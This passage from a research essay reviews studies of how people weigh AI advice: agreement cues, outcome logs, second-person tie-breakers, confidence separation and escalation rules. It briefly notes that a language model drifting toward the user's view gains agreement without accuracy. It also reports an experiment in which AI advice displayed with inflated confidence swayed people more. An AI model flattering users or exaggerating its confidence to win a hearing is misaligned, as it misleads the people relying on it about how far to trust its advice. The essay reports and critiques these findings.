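| The more accurate advisor, over a less accurate one | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| The more agreeing advisor, over a less agreeing one | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| The accurate advisor, over an agreeing one | 54% | 49% | 83% |

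(The four figures between 45% and 54% are not statistically distinguishable from an even split.)

People who saw outcomes overwhelmingly chose accuracy over agreement. People who didn't see them had no consistent preference as a group, although some always picked the accurate advisor and others always picked the agreeing one. When the advisors differed mainly in how often they agreed, people who hadn't seen outcomes preferred the one that agreed more. That preference was weaker among people who had seen outcomes, but the difference was not significant.

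People who prefer an advisor that agrees with them can end up with worse answers. In the dates task, people's answers improved by 9 percentage points with the advisor that agreed less and by 4 with the one that agreed more, partly because the advisor that agreed less was slightly more accurate.

Still, agreement is a reasonable clue under some conditions. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the formula for a question with two possible answers. If the user is right with probability a and the advisor with probability b, and their errors are independent, then

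agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

In the dots task, participants were right 71% of the time. An advisor with 80% accuracy would agree with them on 63% of questions, and one with 60% accuracy on 54%. The better advisor agrees more often, so people can tell the two apart without seeing any outcomes. But this difference shrinks as the user gets worse at the task, and a user who is right only half the time will agree with any independent advisor half the time, regardless of the advisor's accuracy.

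The clue also fails when the advisor's errors aren't independent of the user's. An advisor that repeats the user's answer agrees with her every time and is exactly as accurate as she is. A language model that drifts towards q gains agreement in this way, and so does one that has read the same mistaken article as the user. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people could recognise accurate and well-calibrated advisors without feedback when the errors were independent, but that correlated errors distorted their trust.

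They also propose that people give agreement more weight when they feel sure of their own answer. A manager who is certain about a release date would then lower her rating of her advisor most for doubting it. If she never checks what happened, this is the bootstrapping that Elga warned about.

### What seeing outcomes changes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. The model argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group.

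Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation relied on the helpful model 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded participants 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. One reason, based on the formula, may be that agreement would have carried almost no information about the advisor's accuracy, since students in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right.

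Even 21% is too high for an advisor that is always wrong. On a question with two answers, such an advisor is as useful as a perfect one, because the user can pick the other answer.

Participants relied heavily on the models until they saw mistakes. A record may therefore do more to protect users from a bad advisor than to win trust for a good one. Participants also got feedback immediately, whereas a manager who overrules her advisor on 1 May learns who was right on 30 June, when she may barely remember the argument.

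Keeping the log could also affect a manager's opinion of the advisor. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports three experiments on people who gave feedback to an intelligent system. When the task had an objectively correct answer, giving feedback lowered their trust in the system and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the system improved. A manager who enters the outcomes herself should therefore rely on the totals rather than her impression of the advisor's performance.

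Other experiments have told participants how accurate an AI system is or let them observe it. According to Jones and colleagues' review, people rely more on systems with higher accuracy. But no experiment appears to isolate the advisor's accuracy when it disagrees with the user, which is the figure she needs most.

Jaquiery and Yeung's dots experiment with an accurate and an agreeing advisor comes closest to testing this. Its settings imply that the accurate advisor was right in 62% of its disagreements and the agreeing one in 29%. But the accurate advisor was also right more often overall, at 80% against 63%. This difference is hard to avoid with yes/no answers, because how often an advisor is right when it disagrees depends on its overall accuracy.

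A cleaner experiment would give all participants the same advisor but vary which accuracy figure they see. Suppose the advisor is right 90% of the time overall but in only 60% of its disagreements. Half the participants would see the 90% figure and half the 60% figure, and the researchers would compare how well each group decided when the advisor contradicted them.

### Letting a second person break the tie

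Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied the hybrid confirmation tree, a procedure in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. A person and an AI system answer a question independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person answers without seeing the AI's advice, and that person's answer is final.

Berger and colleagues compared this with the usual arrangement, in which the first person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and the risk that an offender would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and the pooled estimate was about 4.5 points.

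The advantage came from the disagreements, which made up about a third of all cases. The table shows how often each arrangement reached the correct answer in those disagreements.

| | AI was right (21% of all cases) | AI was wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First person decides after seeing the advice | 34% | 80% |
| Second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% |

People who had already answered mostly kept their answer. This helped when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right more often. The second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI twice as often when it was correct. They also agreed with more of its mistakes, since people and AI systems tended to make the same errors in those cases.

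In 100 cases, these figures give about 34 disagreements. The first person would settle 17 or 18 of them correctly and the second person 21. Always following the AI would also settle 21 correctly. So a log in which the AI had won 62% of past disagreements could have helped about as much, on average, as consulting another person. The benefit varies by task, and a second person helps more where people are good at the task.

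The exception that Berger and colleagues found fits this explanation. They also compared the tree with 16 versions of AI advice that came with explanations or similar help. The tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right only 51% of the time. If the AI's and people's errors were independent, the AI was also right in about 87% of the disagreements, but a second person who was almost guessing would side with it only about half the time.

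The tie-breaker's skill therefore matters a great deal. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups by their accuracy without advice. When the tie-breaker came from the most accurate group, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for the weakest first deciders and by 5.6 points for the strongest. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate group, the tree did 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice.

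The procedure adds a lot of work, because it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also hasn't been tested live in this setting. Berger and colleagues combined answers people had given separately, and an employee who knows she is settling a dispute between her boss and an AI system may answer differently.

### An advisor that knows when it is right

A user who keeps the final decision needs help choosing which objections to accept. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) gave each of 110 people one of five AI assistants to help them pick the most common of four colours in a moving cloud of dots. The assistants differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A separation of 50% means a right answer is no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence.

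| AI's accuracy | Separation | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

The least accurate assistant helped people reach the joint highest accuracy. They could follow it when it was confident and trust themselves when it wasn't. They also saw the correct answer after each of the 100 trials, so they could learn what its confidence meant. Someone with a new advisor couldn't learn this without seeing how its answers turned out.

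Ordinary recalibration can't create this ability. If a formula turns every 90% into 70% and every 80% into 65%, the probabilities fit the outcomes better, but the ranking of the answers stays the same. A record can improve the ranking only when combined with other information, such as the user's own probability or, as with the Nairobi alerts, the topic.

### Should an advisor exaggerate to get a hearing?

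If people give good advice too little weight, an advisor could compensate by sounding surer than it is. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or matching a painting to its period. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which stood in for an AI and was right about 80% of the time. Using a model of how people respond to advice, the researchers calculated that people's final answers would be best if the advice was presented with more confidence than was honest.

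New participants, 50 per task, saw the inflated confidence numbers. In the United States, accuracy rose more with inflated than with honest confidence on nearly all the tasks. In a British follow-up with two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the inflated numbers.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. They didn't study whether people adapt over time. Their participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration.

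A user with a log would notice the exaggeration. Suppose an advisor is 70% confident in each of a set of claims, and 70% of them are true, but her screen shows 90%. The expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.25, which is no better than answering 50% every time. Once she has enough outcomes, she will read the advisor's 90% as 70%, and the exaggeration will have no effect. Until then, it will push her towards the advisor's wrong claims as strongly as towards its right ones. Vodrahalli and colleagues' own model predicted that people would be most likely to change their response when the advice was confidently wrong.

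The exaggeration also worked best on the tasks where the advice was most accurate. A manager doesn't know in advance whether her advisor is the better forecaster when they disagree. If the log shows that she moves too little toward the advisor's forecasts, she can give them more weight without the advisor exaggerating p.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had participants judge whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o's calibrated probabilities. For the statements that people decided, showing the exact probability was better than blurring or hiding it. But when the AI was confident, people would have done better if they had just followed it.

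The researchers traced this to overconfidence. Participants gave the AI's probability about the right weight but relied too much on their own judgement. Showing users a better record for the AI wouldn't correct that error, but showing them their own record might. The manager's log contains both records, and telling her "Of the releases you gave an 80% chance, 65% shipped" may help her more than another figure about the advisor.

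The best policy in the experiment let the AI decide alone when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best division of labour would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. But a manager may have a good deal of private knowledge, which participants in such a task mostly lack.

### Three uses for the record

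Suppose the manager again says 80% and her advisor 50%, and she has the log of forty disagreements. The software could show her that 13 of 20 releases shipped after disagreements like this one. She can see how small the sample is and set the history aside if this release is unusual. But she still has to turn the history into a forecast, and displays don't always make people more discerning.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of displaying advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. For each additional percentage point of correct advice that people accepted, they also accepted 0.88 points more of the incorrect advice. That is nearly what would happen if they had agreed with the AI more often regardless of whether it was right. Their accuracy would still rise because the AI was usually right, but the same change would bring almost no gain with an AI that is right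 half the time.

Alternatively, the software could calculate the recalibrated probability and show her 65%. This number already includes her 80%, so if she treats it as the advisor's opinion and moves only halfway towards it, she will count her own view twice and end at 72.5%. She would then announce the date, although 65% is below her threshold of 67%. The display should therefore make clear that 65% is a forecast for cases in which she said 80% and the advisor said 50%. She should depart from it only for a reason that the log can't reflect.

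Her other option is a rule that sends certain disagreements to a colleague. This rule has the most direct evidence of the three, from Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, and it works before the log has any entries. The colleague should give a probability without seeing p or q, and should know enough about releases to do better than chance.

The manager can't do this every time. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) notes that experts in high-stakes settings lose significant time reconciling advice that contradicts them. In the paper's simulations, advisors that spoke up only when the expected benefit outweighed the time lost added more value than conventional ones. The manager can use the same test to decide which disagreements are worth a colleague's time.

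With a forecast of 65%, the manager would lose $1,500 on average by announcing the date, so she wouldn't announce it. Suppose a colleague's opinion is equally likely to move her forecast to 80% or 50%. At 80% she would announce the date and expect to earn $12,000, and at 50% she would stay silent and earn nothing. Asking the colleague is therefore worth $6,000 on average.

Now suppose she says 100% and the advisor says 70%. The gap is the same size, but giving the advisor's forecast a weight of one half moves hers to 85%. If the colleague could move it only to 70% or 100%, she would announce either way, so the colleague's opinion would not affect this decision. A rule that escalates every gap above 0.30 would treat the two cases alike. A better rule would escalate when another opinion could move her forecast across the threshold.
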